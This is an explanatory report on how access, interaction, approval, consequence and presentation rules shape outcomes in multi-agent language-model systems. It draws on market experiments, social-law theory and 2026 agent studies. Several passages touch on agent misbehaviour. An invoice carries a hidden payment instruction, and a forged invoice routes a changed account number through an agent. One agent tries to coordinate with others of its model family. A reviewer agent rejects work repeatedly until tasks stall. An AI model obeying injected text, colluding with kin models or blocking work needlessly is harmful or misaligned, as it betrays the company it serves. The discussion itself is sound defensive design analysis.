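# How permission and tool-access rules shape outcomes in multi-agent AI systems

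## What counts as a rule in a multi-agent AI system?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work in one software environment, each with its own instructions, information and means of acting. Organisations use such systems to process invoices, answer customers, write software and run supply chains. What the system does depends partly on the agents' choices and partly on its rules, which are the arrangements someone made before any agent chose anything, such as which files each agent can open, which agents can exchange messages and whose consent a payment needs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to study the whole arrangement as well as the individual agents, which is that agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe group. The paper covers systems in which a single organisation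 controls how all the agents are set up and is therefore in a position to write the rules.

Here, an agent is a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) joined to software that lets it act. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and the values to run it with, such as a payment function with an amount and an account number. The surrounding software, which Reid and colleagues call scaffolding, reads the message, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The software can also refuse to run the function. The model then writes another call or stops. Many systems connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes as a clean and uniform way for agents to reach outside tools.

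A company might use three agents to pay its suppliers. The reader opens invoices that arrive by email and records the supplier, the amount and the bank account. The checker compares this record with the purchase order and the company's register of suppliers. The payer sends the money. An orchestrator passes each invoice from one agent to the next. Here the orchestrator is a short program, but in other systems it is often an agent that divides a task and decides who does each part. If the program also fixed every tool call in advance, and the models only filled in values, Reid and colleagues would class the system as a workflow rather than a system of agents. The two differ in degree, by how many decisions the designers leave to the models.

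### Five kinds of rule

Access rules set what an agent may read and which tools it may call. For example, an agent that can open an inbox but has no payment function cannot send money, even if an invoice contains a hidden instruction to do so. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a design framework for organisations built around agents, defines permission as a boundary, enforced from outside the agent, on the resources it can read, the tools and channels it can use, and the places it can write to.

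Interaction rules determine which agents may message which others, and in what order. In the company's first design, the payer receives the invoice only after the checker reports to the orchestrator. Suppose the designers later let the reader message the payer directly to save time on urgent bills. The payer could then pay an invoice that the checker has not reviewed, even though no agent has gained a tool.

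Approval rules determine whose consent an action needs. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with three versions of a bank that owes a client compensation. In the first, the case handler has no access to payments and the client gets nothing. In the second, the case handler pays the client directly. In the third, the case handler can only request a payment, and a separate reviewer can only approve one. The second and third banks can produce the same outcome, but the third needs two principals to do it. A principal is a person or agent that holds authority and to whom the use of that authority can be traced. The invoice company might use the third arrangement for bills above €10,000, with a finance officer as the reviewer.

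Consequence rules determine what follows from an action and who bears the loss when it goes wrong. The company could charge a mistaken payment to the payer's budget, or suspend the payer after two mistakes. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested parties, treats consequence rules separately from other rules. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents, with decision rules that limit which outcomes can happen and transfer rules that attach payments, rewards or penalties to those outcomes. If the payer is a language model, a charge in a ledger it never reads cannot change its choices. Suspension works whether or not the payer reads the ledger, because it takes away the payment function.

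Presentation rules decide which actions appear in the list of tools that the agent reads. The software may accept both "pay" and "hold for review" from the payer while the list contains only "pay". The payer still has permission to do both, but a model will seldom choose "hold for review" if nothing in its input mentions it. A conventional program would run the same way whatever the list contained, because its calls are written into its code.

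Instructions in an agent's prompt are a borderline case. An instruction such as "Never pay an unverified invoice" counts as a rule because the designers fixed its text and the paying agent reads it. But it doesn't block any action, so it has an effect only if the model acts on it.

### Permission, assignment and authority

This report distinguishes between permission, assignment and authority, which overlap in everyday English. A permission is an action the software will not stop an agent from taking. An assignment is the work and resources that someone has told the agent are its own. Authority covers the outcomes a principal can bring about, alone or with others, by any means the system does not block.

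Changing a supplier's bank account in the invoice company's register shows how permission, assignment and authority can differ. The checker has write access to the register so that it can correct misspelt addresses. That access also covers account numbers, so the checker has permission to change them even though its assignment covers only addresses. The payer is assigned to fix payments that bounce because of a wrong account number, but it has neither the permission nor the authority to change the number, since it has no write access and cannot message the checker. The reader has no write access and no such assignment, but it can still change the account number by putting a new one in its own record, because the checker copies the reader's recorded details into the register when tidying it. A fraudster can therefore change the number by sending the reader a convincing invoice.

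The reader's position illustrates the distinction between permission and authority that Miller and Shapiro drew for ordinary software in *Paradigm Regained*. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though he lacks permission. His authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and what Alice does with hers. Karp (2026) gives a simpler example in a post to a computer-security mailing list. A program has permission to call a service, and the service updates a database in response, so the program has authority to make that update.

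A list of permissions therefore doesn't show how much authority a program has. If the checker confirmed every new account number with the supplier, the reader would lose all its authority over the register, even though no permission had changed. Miller and Shapiro deal with this by making two estimates. The first is based only on the arrangement of permissions and covers whatever could happen if every program on the path cooperated. The second also accounts for how some of those programs actually behave, so it gives a tighter limit. Chen and colleagues also study what the rules allow rather than how often it happens, but they credit a principal with an outcome only if its participation is necessary. Since the checker could change the account number without the reader, their measure would give the reader no credit for that change. Miller and Shapiro's broader notion is the better guide to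 what a forged invoice can cause.

Assignment matters most where permissions are broad. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), an experimental study, two agents each prepare a software release on a shared platform. Both have a technical role that lets them cancel or restart any job in the project, but each agent's delegation covers only its own sequence of jobs. The study counts an action as a violation only if it is permitted, falls outside the agent's delegation and changes the state of the system, so a blocked attempt does not count. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), a system for managing deployed agents, makes a similar distinction, with separate checks on whether the sender may delegate a task, whether the receiving agent owns it, and whether a protected action within it has permission.

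### The notation

A single expression holds these pieces together:

outcome = F(R, b, e)

R is the rule set, meaning everything the designers have fixed about which actions are possible, who sees what, who acts when and what follows. The letter b stands for the agents' behaviours, one for each agent. A behaviour is the way an agent chooses among the actions open to it. (Machine-learning papers call this a policy, but in security that word means a set of access rules.) The environment, e, is everything else, such as the invoices that arrive, the bank's opening hours and the suppliers' honesty. F stands for running the system. Language models pick their words partly at random and may act differently in identical conditions, so F normally gives a range of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and experiments compare how often those outcomes occur.

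"Rules shape outcomes" then has an exact meaning. For two rule sets R₁ and R₂, with the same agents in the same environment,

F(R₁, b, e) ≠ F(R₂, b, e).

How much a better agent improves a system's results depends on the system's rules. For illustration, suppose the reader copies the account number wrongly on 20 of every 1,000 invoices, the checker catches 18 of those errors, and the payer pays every invoice it receives. With the same agents, the company makes 2 wrong payments per 1,000 invoices under R₁, where every invoice passes through the checker, and 20 under R₂, where the reader writes straight to the payer. A perfect checker would prevent the 2 wrong payments under R₁ but none of the 20 under R₂, because no invoices would reach it.

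Agents can act differently even when b stays the same. An example that Rauba and colleagues use to explain incentives also shows this. An employer hires a worker for a gold mine but cannot see whether the worker makes an effort. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500, and effort raises the chance of the $2,000 find from one third to two thirds. A worker on a fixed wage finds effort a burden and gains nothing from it, so the worker shirks. The employer therefore pays the lowest possible wage, zero, and expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a $2,000 find, the same worker works hard, and the employer expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus. The worker still chooses whichever option leaves the worker best off, but the bonus has changed which option that is.

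Rules therefore affect outcomes both as information the agent considers and as limits on what it can do. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after IT services, includes both in one formula. The agent's next decision is drawn from a function π, whose inputs include the evidence so far, the catalogue of tools and the set of permissions. A separate condition limits any resulting action to those permitted without a new human decision. This limit holds even if the agent misreads the permissions. According to the survey, more evidence can make an agent surer of its diagnosis but cannot loosen the limit.

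### Where the distinction comes from

The habit of describing a situation separately from the people in it owes much to Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how fishers, farmers and foresters share resources that anyone could exhaust. In *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, Ostrom (2011) recalls that she and her colleagues kept "the actor" apart from "the situation" so that different theories of behaviour would fit the same framework. A situation has seven working parts, which match the parts of a formal game, and a type of rule acts on each. Her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, lists these types, and each has a counterpart in the invoice company.

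| Ostrom's type | What it fixes | In the invoice company | Nearest of the five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | How actors enter or leave a position | Only a registered agent can serve as payer | Access |
| Position | Which positions exist, and how many actors hold each | One reader, one checker, one payer | Access |
| Choice | What the holder of a position may, must or must not do | The checker may edit the supplier register | Access |
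| Scope | Which outcomes are within reach | Money can go only to accounts in the register | Access |
| Information | Channels of communication, and what actors must, may or must not share | The checker reports only to the orchestrator | Interaction |
| Aggregation | How several actors' decisions combine into one result | Large bills also need the finance officer | Approval |
| Payoff | Who receives the benefits and who bears the costs | Mistaken payments come out of the payer's budget | Consequence |

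The table has no row for presentation, meaning how tools are described to a model. Information rules come closest, but a language model learns about its tools from something like a menu that somebody else wrote, and a fisher does not learn what a net can do that way.

Ostrom also distinguished rules-in-form, which are written down, from rules-in-use, which people follow. The invoice company could have a written instruction to confirm every new bank account by telephone but no agent that can make calls. Her test for a rule-in-use is whether participants would cite it to explain and justify their actions to one another. This test works poorly for language models, which typically compose their explanations after the fact, as Rauba and colleagues point out. A log of tool calls is better evidence of which rules the agents follow. For the same reason, R has to describe the rules as they operate,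 meaning the limits the software imposes and the text the agents receive.

Her fieldwork gives reason not to read too much into R alone. Her team coded 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems, and she hoped to find the particular rules that went with success, but she gave up because the rules varied too much from site to site. Physical conditions and the character of the community also shape the result, and the effect of changing one rule can depend on the others in force, so F does not split into a part for R and a part for everything else.

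Computer scientists applied the separation in electronic institutions, software that regulates how independent programs interact. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two tools from this work. A designer uses ISLANDER to specify the roles, rules and protocols of an interaction, and AMELI enforces them while the agents run by mediating between the agents and applying sanctions for violations. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) defines an institution as a set of artifacts, roles, actions and norms, without including any particular agent. Under one norm, a customer pays before the waiter serves food, whoever or whatever plays the waiter. *Embracing AWKWARD! Real-time Adjustment of Reactive Plans Using Social Norms* (2022) builds on a related framework, OperA, mainly because OperA can specify an interaction without knowledge of the agents' internal design.

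This ignorance was a convenience for the designers of those systems, because programmers had written the agents' beliefs, goals and plans explicitly and could look them up. Bădică and colleagues stress that the knowledge behind a language model's behaviour is a black box, with no easy way to see inside. The company's designers can inspect every line of R but can learn about b only by watching the agents act. They therefore have a strong reason to want rules that work whatever b is. Researchers had earlier looked for such rules in their work on social laws, which restrict in advance what each agent may do so that the agents' actions cannot clash.

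## Can rules settle an outcome whatever the agents choose?

A rule can make an outcome impossible, or it can only change how often the agents bring it about. If the invoice company's software refuses any payment to an account outside the supplier register, no such payment goes through, whether the payer is careful, careless or deceived by a fraudster. Charging bad payments to the payer's budget can change how often they happen, but they remain possible.

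An outcome is reachable under rule set R in environment e if F(R, b, e) gives it a probability above zero for at least one behaviour b. Reach(R, e) is the set of all such outcomes. The rules settle a question whatever the agents choose only if the answer is the same for every outcome in Reach(R, e). Once the software blocks payments to unregistered accounts, no outcome in the set includes such a payment. But the set still contains outcomes in which an honest supplier waits for months, because the payer may never call its payment function. Removing actions can prevent events but cannot make an idle agent act, so to guarantee that suppliers get their money, the software would have to do something itself, such as sending every approved payment on its due date.

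Many real rules do both, since an agent that loses one option has to choose among the rest. Tennenholtz (1999) studied this combination in *On social constraints for rational agents*. His agents are rational but obey whatever laws the designer imposes, and he presents the work as a complement to mechanism design, which relies on incentives.

### Traders that bid at random

One way to find out how much the rules contribute is to use agents that do not think. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in a market with "zero-intelligence" programs that submitted random bids and offers.

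Their market was a continuous double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any moment. When a new bid meets the lowest asking price, or a new asking price meets the highest bid, the buyer and seller trade at the price that was posted first. Each buyer has a value, which is what one unit is worth to it, and each seller has a cost. A trade creates a surplus equal to the value minus the cost, and the price only determines how the two traders split it. Efficiency is the total surplus from all trades as a share of the largest total possible.

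Ladley's review of zero-intelligence models describes the comparison between these programs and human traders, who were graduate business students. The programs came in two versions: unconstrained traders, which could quote prices at which they would lose money, and constrained traders, which could not. A constrained buyer drew its bid from the range between zero and its value, and a constrained seller drew its asking price from the range between its cost and an upper limit. Every price in the range was equally likely (Cliff, 2021, *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*).

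The random traders did not reach an efficient allocation when they were free to make losses, but banning losses raised efficiency close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

### A market with four traders

A small market shows the ban's effect. Two buyers value a good at 10 and 4, and two sellers can supply it at costs of 2 and 9. Each trader wants one trade, and trading continues until no permitted pair remains. The best result is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, for a surplus of 8.

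If any pair may trade, both buyers get a unit and both sellers supply one. Total surplus is (10 + 4) − (2 + 9) = 3, whoever trades with whom. If the rules ban trades at a loss, the buyer who values a unit at 4 can no longer trade with the seller whose cost is 9, and the total depends on which trade happens first.

| First trade | What can follow | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer at 10 with seller at 2 (surplus 8) | Nothing, because the remaining pair would lose 5 | 8 |
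| Buyer at 10 with seller at 9 (surplus 1) | Buyer at 4 with seller at 2 (surplus 2) | 3 |
| Buyer at 4 with seller at 2 (surplus 2) | Buyer at 10 with seller at 9 (surplus 1) | 3 |

If the first permitted pair is picked at random, with equal odds for each, the surplus is 8 with probability 1/3 and 3 otherwise, or 4.67 on average. Without the ban, total surplus is always 3, provided the traders keep going until nobody is left. The ban therefore raises the average but doesn't settle the result. If traders may stop whenever they like, the ban still guarantees that no trade destroys value, but total surplus could be anywhere from 0 to 8.

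An average of 4.67 is 58% of the maximum, well short of what Gode and Sunder found. Part of the difference is that their traders quoted prices, and random prices favour the better matches. Suppose a random pair meets, the buyer draws a bid between zero and its value, the seller draws an asking price between its cost and 10, and they trade if the bid is at least as high. The buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 then agree 40% of the time, compared with 5% for the buyer at 10 and the seller at 9, and about 6% for the buyer at 4 and the seller at 2. If pairs keep meeting until one agrees, the first trade is the best one with probability 0.78, and average surplus rises to 6.90, or 86% of the maximum. This happens without any trader looking for a good partner, because a buyer with a high value can bid high and a seller with a low cost can ask for little.

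A stricter rule would permit only the trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, so any trade that occurred would produce a gain of 8. To write this rule, the designer would have to know all four traders' values and costs. If the designer has to ask the traders for these numbers, the result again depends on their choices, because they choose what to report.

### Where the random traders fall short

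Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices in the constrained market converged to the equilibrium price, where the quantity buyers want equals the quantity sellers offer. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that this result depended on the markets Gode and Sunder had chosen. When supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price among random traders can differ significantly from equilibrium, and a probability calculation predicts by how much.

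*Market-Based Systems*, a set of lectures by Cliff (2008), explains why random bids and asking prices can produce an average trade price near equilibrium. A trade needs a bid at least as high as the asking price, so the distribution of trade prices depends on where the range of random bids overlaps the range of random asking prices. If that distribution is symmetric around the equilibrium price, the average is close to equilibrium, even though no trader has learned anything. A lopsided distribution moves the average away from equilibrium.

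In an extreme case, ten sellers each have a cost of 50 and five buyers each value the good at 100. Competition among the surplus sellers should push the price down to 50. But constrained random traders can trade at any price from 50 to 100, so their average price will be above 50 unless every trade happens at 50. Efficiency doesn't suffer, because once each buyer has found a seller, total surplus is 5 × 50 = 250 whatever the prices. The ban and the auction can therefore produce the full gains from trade even when the price, and with it each side's share of those gains, differs from the competitive outcome.

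Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a slightly cleverer program, the "zero-intelligence-plus" trader. Sellers set prices at a profit margin above their cost, and buyers bid at a margin below their value. Each trader adjusts its margin based on the latest quote and whether anyone accepted it. Markets of these traders came significantly closer to the human data than markets of random ones. The rules were of the same kind, so the improvement came from the traders' behavior.

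In Gjerstad and Shachat's simulations of the constrained traders, reported in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, the median standard deviation of trade prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in sessions with human subjects. They also tested a program that uses recent quotes and trades to estimate how likely others are to accept a price, then picks the price with the highest expected gain. The median for this program was 1.74, almost the same as for the human subjects.

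Gjerstad and Shachat have a more basic objection to the ban itself, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint and treated as part of the market's discipline. A market organiser has good reason to stop a buyer from bidding more money than it has. But the experiment also required that no buyer have more money than the good was worth to it. No real market could enforce that, because the organiser would have to find out each buyer's private value, search the buyer for extra cash and confiscate it. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the ban describes traders who refuse to lose money. On that reading, it belongs in b, and the experiment shows how well an auction can perform when that refusal is its agents' only sensible habit.

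The objection is right about ordinary markets, but it applies less to software agents that one company controls. If the company gives each purchasing agent a price ceiling and its payment software refuses anything higher, the ban holds whatever the agent chooses. The ban is less dependable if the agent works out for itself what a purchase is worth, because it then depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimate.

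The claim that still holds is about total surplus. In the kind of market Gode and Sunder tested, a double auction with a ban on losses brings even random traders close to full efficiency. This result is an average over random behaviour, so it doesn't guarantee efficiency when a trader refuses to trade or holds out for an absurd price. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) writes more cautiously than in the 1993 paper that some important market outcomes are robust to the traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it.

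The division of the gains is one outcome that depends on the agents as well as the rules. Cliff's lectures report a 2001 experiment in which IBM researchers put human traders and trading programs into the same auction. The zero-intelligence-plus traders took more of the surplus than the humans, with an average efficiency of 1.030 compared with 0.876. A group can score above 1 by capturing gains that would have gone to the other group at the equilibrium price.

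### Laws that prevent collisions

Research on social laws sought guaranteed outcomes rather than good average ones. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a project to fill a planned Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could plan for every encounter. The robots could negotiate whenever two of them were about to collide, but with many robots they might have to negotiate at every step. A law that every robot keeps to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without negotiation.

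A social law must rule out bad joint states while leaving every agent able to reach its goals. A joint state describes all the agents together, so two robots on the same square are in a bad joint state even if either could safely be there alone. A law that forbade all movement would prevent collisions, but it would also stop the robots from reaching their goals.

Shoham and Tennenholtz answered this question for robots on a square grid with n rows and n columns. Each robot receives destinations at random times and can move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is. Their simplest law requires every robot to move constantly along one fixed loop that snakes through every square. The robots move in step, so they never collide, even without sensors, and each reaches any destination within a number of steps proportional to n². But on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, a robot may have to take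 almost a million steps to reach the square behind it.

A more flexible law lays a coarse grid of one-way streets over the squares. Traffic goes right on odd-numbered streets and left on even-numbered ones, and the cross streets alternate between down and up. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and a robot on a cross street wins a tie. Further rules govern how a robot moves within the block that contains its destination. The robots now need to sense others one square away. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, none collide, and a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n, or about three times as long when t = n. The robots can also choose their next destination and their route.

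### The formal problem

In the general version, each agent is in one of a finite set of states and picks from a finite set of actions. A constraint is a pair (a, φ), which forbids action a in every state where condition φ is true. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action.

A law that restricts every agent shrinks each agent's own list of actions, but it also makes the results of the remaining actions easier to predict, because the other agents have fewer options too. A driver who turns left at a junction may complete the turn or crash, depending on what the other cars do. If everyone must obey traffic rules, the driver can count on completing it.

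Some states are focal, meaning an agent may start from them or need to reach them. A plan tells an agent what to do in every state, and a legal plan never uses a forbidden action. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, there is a legal plan that always takes the agent from s₁ to s₂, whatever legal actions the other agents take. Their computational problem is to find a useful law or report that none exists.

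The invoice company could use a law of this form. In the bad joint state, the reader has changed the account number after the checker approved the invoice but before the payer sends the money. The constraint (edit the record, the checker has approved the invoice) rules this out. But if the reader notices an honest mistake after approval and no agent can reopen the record, the invoice can never be paid correctly, so the law prevents the bad state without being useful. Letting the checker withdraw its approval solves this.

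Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think there is none. The problem is hard because bans interact. Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof builds cases where an action helps the agent at one step only if the law forbids a different action, which the agent may need at another step. Even if each of 30 actions is either allowed or forbidden everywhere, there are 2³⁰, or more than a billion, possible laws.

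They point out that designers need to solve the problem only once, before the agents start, so a slow search may be acceptable. They also found cases where the search is fast. In one, an agent's state divides into a few components, such as a robot's location, its orientation and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect how each component changes. This is a reason to build an agent system from parts that interact in few ways, because its designers then have a better chance of finding and checking a law.

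A system may have several useful laws, and some restrict the agents more than necessary. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) proposed choosing a useful law with as few constraints as possible. This gives each agent the most room to change its plans when its abilities or goals change, without getting in the others' way.

### What the guarantee assumes

A useful law guarantees only that a legal plan to each goal exists. An agent still has to find the plan and follow it. For example, a robot could obey every traffic law and never reach its destination because it keeps driving around the same block.

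The guarantee also holds only if the list of actions is complete and describes each action correctly. The proof that the robots never collide covers moves to a neighbouring square, so it doesn't apply to one robot pushing another. The invoice company can easily check a list containing "send payment" and "edit record". But if an agent also has a tool that runs any command on a computer, that one entry covers an enormous number of actions, some of which may change the supplier register without using "edit record".

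The guarantee also requires that no agent break the rule. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that all the agents obey, and they leave open how vulnerable their robots would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, a designer may consider it irrational to follow some of the laws. A law that appears only in the agents' prompts removes nothing from the reachable set, because the agents can still break it. Software can enforce a law by refusing forbidden calls, but the guarantee then depends on the program that refuses them and on agents having no way to bypass it. Learned agents can make it harder to rely on this assumption and on the list being complete.

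## How much do outcomes change when only the rules change?

An experimenter can estimate how much rules change the odds of an outcome by keeping the agents (b) and their task (e) fixed and changing only the rule set (R). Several studies from 2026 do this with language models. Most of the rules they vary govern who acts when, who sees what or who pays, and only a few govern which actions an agent may take.

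### One market, five sets of trading rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, put four buyers and four sellers into a small market and changed only the rules of exchange. Each agent could trade one unit per period. The buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. Total surplus is largest when the three keenest buyers trade with the three cheapest sellers:

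(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 70 + 45 + 5 = 120.

A fourth trade, between the buyer at 50 and the seller at 85, would lose 35. At any price from 65 to 70, three buyers are willing to buy and three sellers are willing to sell, so this is the competitive price range. At those prices, the buyers would receive between 42% and 54% of the surplus.

Each agent knew its own value or cost and the history of earlier periods. The software lowered any bid above a buyer's value and raised any asking price below a seller's cost, so no agent could trade at a loss. Chupilkin used four models from 2025 (GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and ran ten markets of five periods for each model under each set of rules.

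| Trading rules | How a trade happens | Share of the 120 realised | Trades per period | Buyers' share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits one sealed price, and software pairs the highest bids with the lowest asking prices | 88.6% | 2.55 | Under half |
| Continuous double auction | Agents take one turn each, in random order, and accept an offer or post one | 71.5% | 2.42 | Under half |
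| Posted offers | Sellers post prices, and each buyer picks one or passes | 66.5% | 1.52 | 83.7% |
| Posted bids | Buyers post prices, and each seller picks one or passes | 66.2% | 1.41 | 14.3% |
| Bilateral bargaining | Software pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side names one price | 56.4% | 1.91 | About half |

The call market did best because its software matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and stops when a bid is below the asking price. The agents don't have to find partners or judge their timing. They don't have to reveal their true limits either, since a buyer at 100 who bids only 75 still trades with a seller at 30 who asks for 60. Hard bargaining can easily prevent the trade between the buyer at 70 and the seller at 65, but that trade is worth only 4% of the total.

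In the posted-price markets, on average about half of the three efficient trades never happened. Buyers choose at the same time and each seller has one unit, so if two buyers pick the cheapest offer, one of them gets nothing, even if it would have accepted another seller's price. Chupilkin does not report how many trades were lost this way. The side that posted the prices also got the smaller share, which Chupilkin attributes to agents often posting prices generous enough to ensure that someone accepted.

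Bilateral bargaining limits surplus even before anyone proposes a price, because a buyer who values the good highly may be paired with a high-cost seller. If every pairing is equally likely and every pair that can gain from a trade agrees on one, average surplus is 101.25, or 84% of the maximum. The pairing rule accounts for about 16 points of the shortfall. The other 28 points come from pairs that could have gained but didn't agree. Each side makes a single proposal, so a buyer at 90 who bids 60 and a seller at 45 who asks for 62 don't trade. Bilateral bargaining was the least efficient of the five markets, even though the trades that did happen had prices closer to the competitive range than in any of the others.

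The double auction result differs from Gode and Sunder's, whose random traders came close to full efficiency. Those traders could keep quoting until someone accepted, while Chupilkin's agents had one turn per period. An agent that opened with a cautious price could not improve it, and the last agent to arrive could only accept an existing offer, since nobody remained to take a new one. Chupilkin found that agents in this market bid further below their values and asked further above their costs. They still traded often, but extra trades can go with a lower total surplus, as in the earlier example with four traders.

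The averages combine models that behaved quite differently. Each entry below is the percentage of the maximum surplus.

| Trading rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
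| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Changing the rules moved a single model's score by 38 to 65 points, while changing the model under a single set of rules moved the score by 20 to 54 points. The two effects also interact. Gemini did very badly in the double auction but came close to the 84% ceiling in bilateral bargaining, and Claude did better in the double auction than in the call market. A designer who had tested only one model could have chosen the wrong market for another.

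These numbers come from one set of values and costs, and each entry is based on only ten independent markets. The software also recorded a pass whenever it could not interpret a reply, so some missed trades may be formatting errors. Even so, the largest differences are too big to dismiss, and the two posted-price markets divide the surplus in opposite ways, as expected if the rules were responsible.

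### Reviews and payment

Chupilkin's agents always paid for what they bought and traded identical units whose worth they knew. *House Rules*, a 2026 study, relaxed both conditions. Its agents played in a poker tournament that rated their skill, bought and sold code in a marketplace, and talked in a public chat. Removing public reviews while keeping the same cooperative prompt cut purchases over three hours from 12.2 to 2.5.

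A buyer of code may not know whether it works until after paying, and reviews can help. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among agents, a seller saves 1 by making a low-quality product. A customised product costs the buyer 3 and is worth 6 if the quality is high but only 3 if it is low. A standard product costs 1 and is worth 2 even if the quality is low. A buyer who expects low quality therefore chooses the standard product, and each side gains 1. If the buyer could trust the seller to make a good customised product, the buyer would gain 3 and the seller 2. When buyers publish reviews, a seller can recover the cost of quality through later sales. In the study's simulated market of six sellers and six buyers, sharing reviews raised total welfare for most of the models tested, although GPT-4o mini did about equally well either way.

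*House Rules* also changed the payment rule so that a purchase credited the seller without charging the buyer. Purchases rose from 12.2 to 32.0. The increase is unsurprising because buying was free, and it doesn't show that agents obtained more useful code. Under this rule, two agents could both make money by selling each other worthless files. A company that paid its agents for completed transactions would have the same problem.

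The abstract of *House Rules* does not give margins of error or the number of runs for each of these comparisons. The study's released data contain 39 runs plus matched controls, but those runs also cover changes in scoring, in the mix of agents and in whether agents can see which model family the others belong to. Because the study tests so many rules, the figures are better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its exact size. The evidence on visible model names is even weaker. One agent tried to coordinate with others of its own model, and none replied.

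Payment rules can also change which agents take part. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market, agents hire one another, judge the work and set the payment. Every six rounds, the software removes the poorest agent and copies the wealthiest. Two versions of this market with different payment rules could start with identical agents and contain different ones after a few removals. Any difference in their final results would then reflect the rules' effects on both the agents' choices and which agents survived. The effect of rules on who bears a loss may also depend on the model.

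### Approval gates and endless revision

Agents that share a task need rules about who drafts, who reviews and who carries out the work. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) compares a single agent and seven sets of such rules, each modelled on a historical government. In a pipeline, each agent hands its work to the next. In a cluster, several agents work in parallel and a later stage collects the results. In a consensus structure, agents vote on a proposal. A gated pipeline adds review stages, called gates, where an agent approves or rejects the work.

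The structure based on China's Tang dynasty has one gate. A planner drafts a plan, a reviewer approves it or sends it back, and six "ministries" carry out an approved plan in parallel. Fei and colleagues define gate density as

ρ = g / |S|,

where g is the number of gates and |S| is the number of stages. The Tang structure has one gate among six stages, so ρ is 0.17. The structure based on the United States federal government has five gates among nine stages, so ρ is 0.56.

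One program ran every structure with three models on PinchBench, a set of 23 short tasks such as managing a calendar, drafting an email or editing files. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Structure | Type | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han | Pipeline | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet | Pipeline | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
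| Mongol | Pipeline | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang | Gated pipeline | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| US federal | Gated pipeline | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo | Cluster | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athenian | Consensus | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

Fei and colleagues report a gap of 57.1 points between the best and worst arrangements for MiniMax, but the worst arrangement was a single agent. Among the seven group structures, the gap was 45.2 points for MiniMax, 58.6 for Kimi and 60.5 for Gemini. Each model did best with a different structure.

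The Tang structure's failure with Kimi shows how a review rule can defeat its purpose. In 18 of the 23 tasks, the reviewer never approved a plan, and the agents kept revising until they reached the 32-step limit. The reviewer rejected work up to 15 times in a row. If each attempt had an even chance of approval, that would happen about once in 33,000 tasks, so more attempts were unlikely to help. Fei and colleagues attribute the loops to the model's difficulty meeting the review criteria. But Kimi was also the reviewer, and it may have been too strict. With MiniMax, the same structure needed an average of 5.9 steps and earned the highest score.

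Fei and colleagues propose gate density as a predictor of such loops, but their own results give this little support. The US federal structure has more than three times the density, yet it averaged only 6.7 steps with Kimi, because a rejection there ends the task and no loop can form. Ending the task also loses work, and with MiniMax this structure scored zero on 12 of the 23 tasks. What happens after a rejection seems to matter more than the number of gates, although two gated structures are too few to be sure. Loops also can't explain the Tang structure's poor score with Gemini, where it averaged only 5.6 steps.

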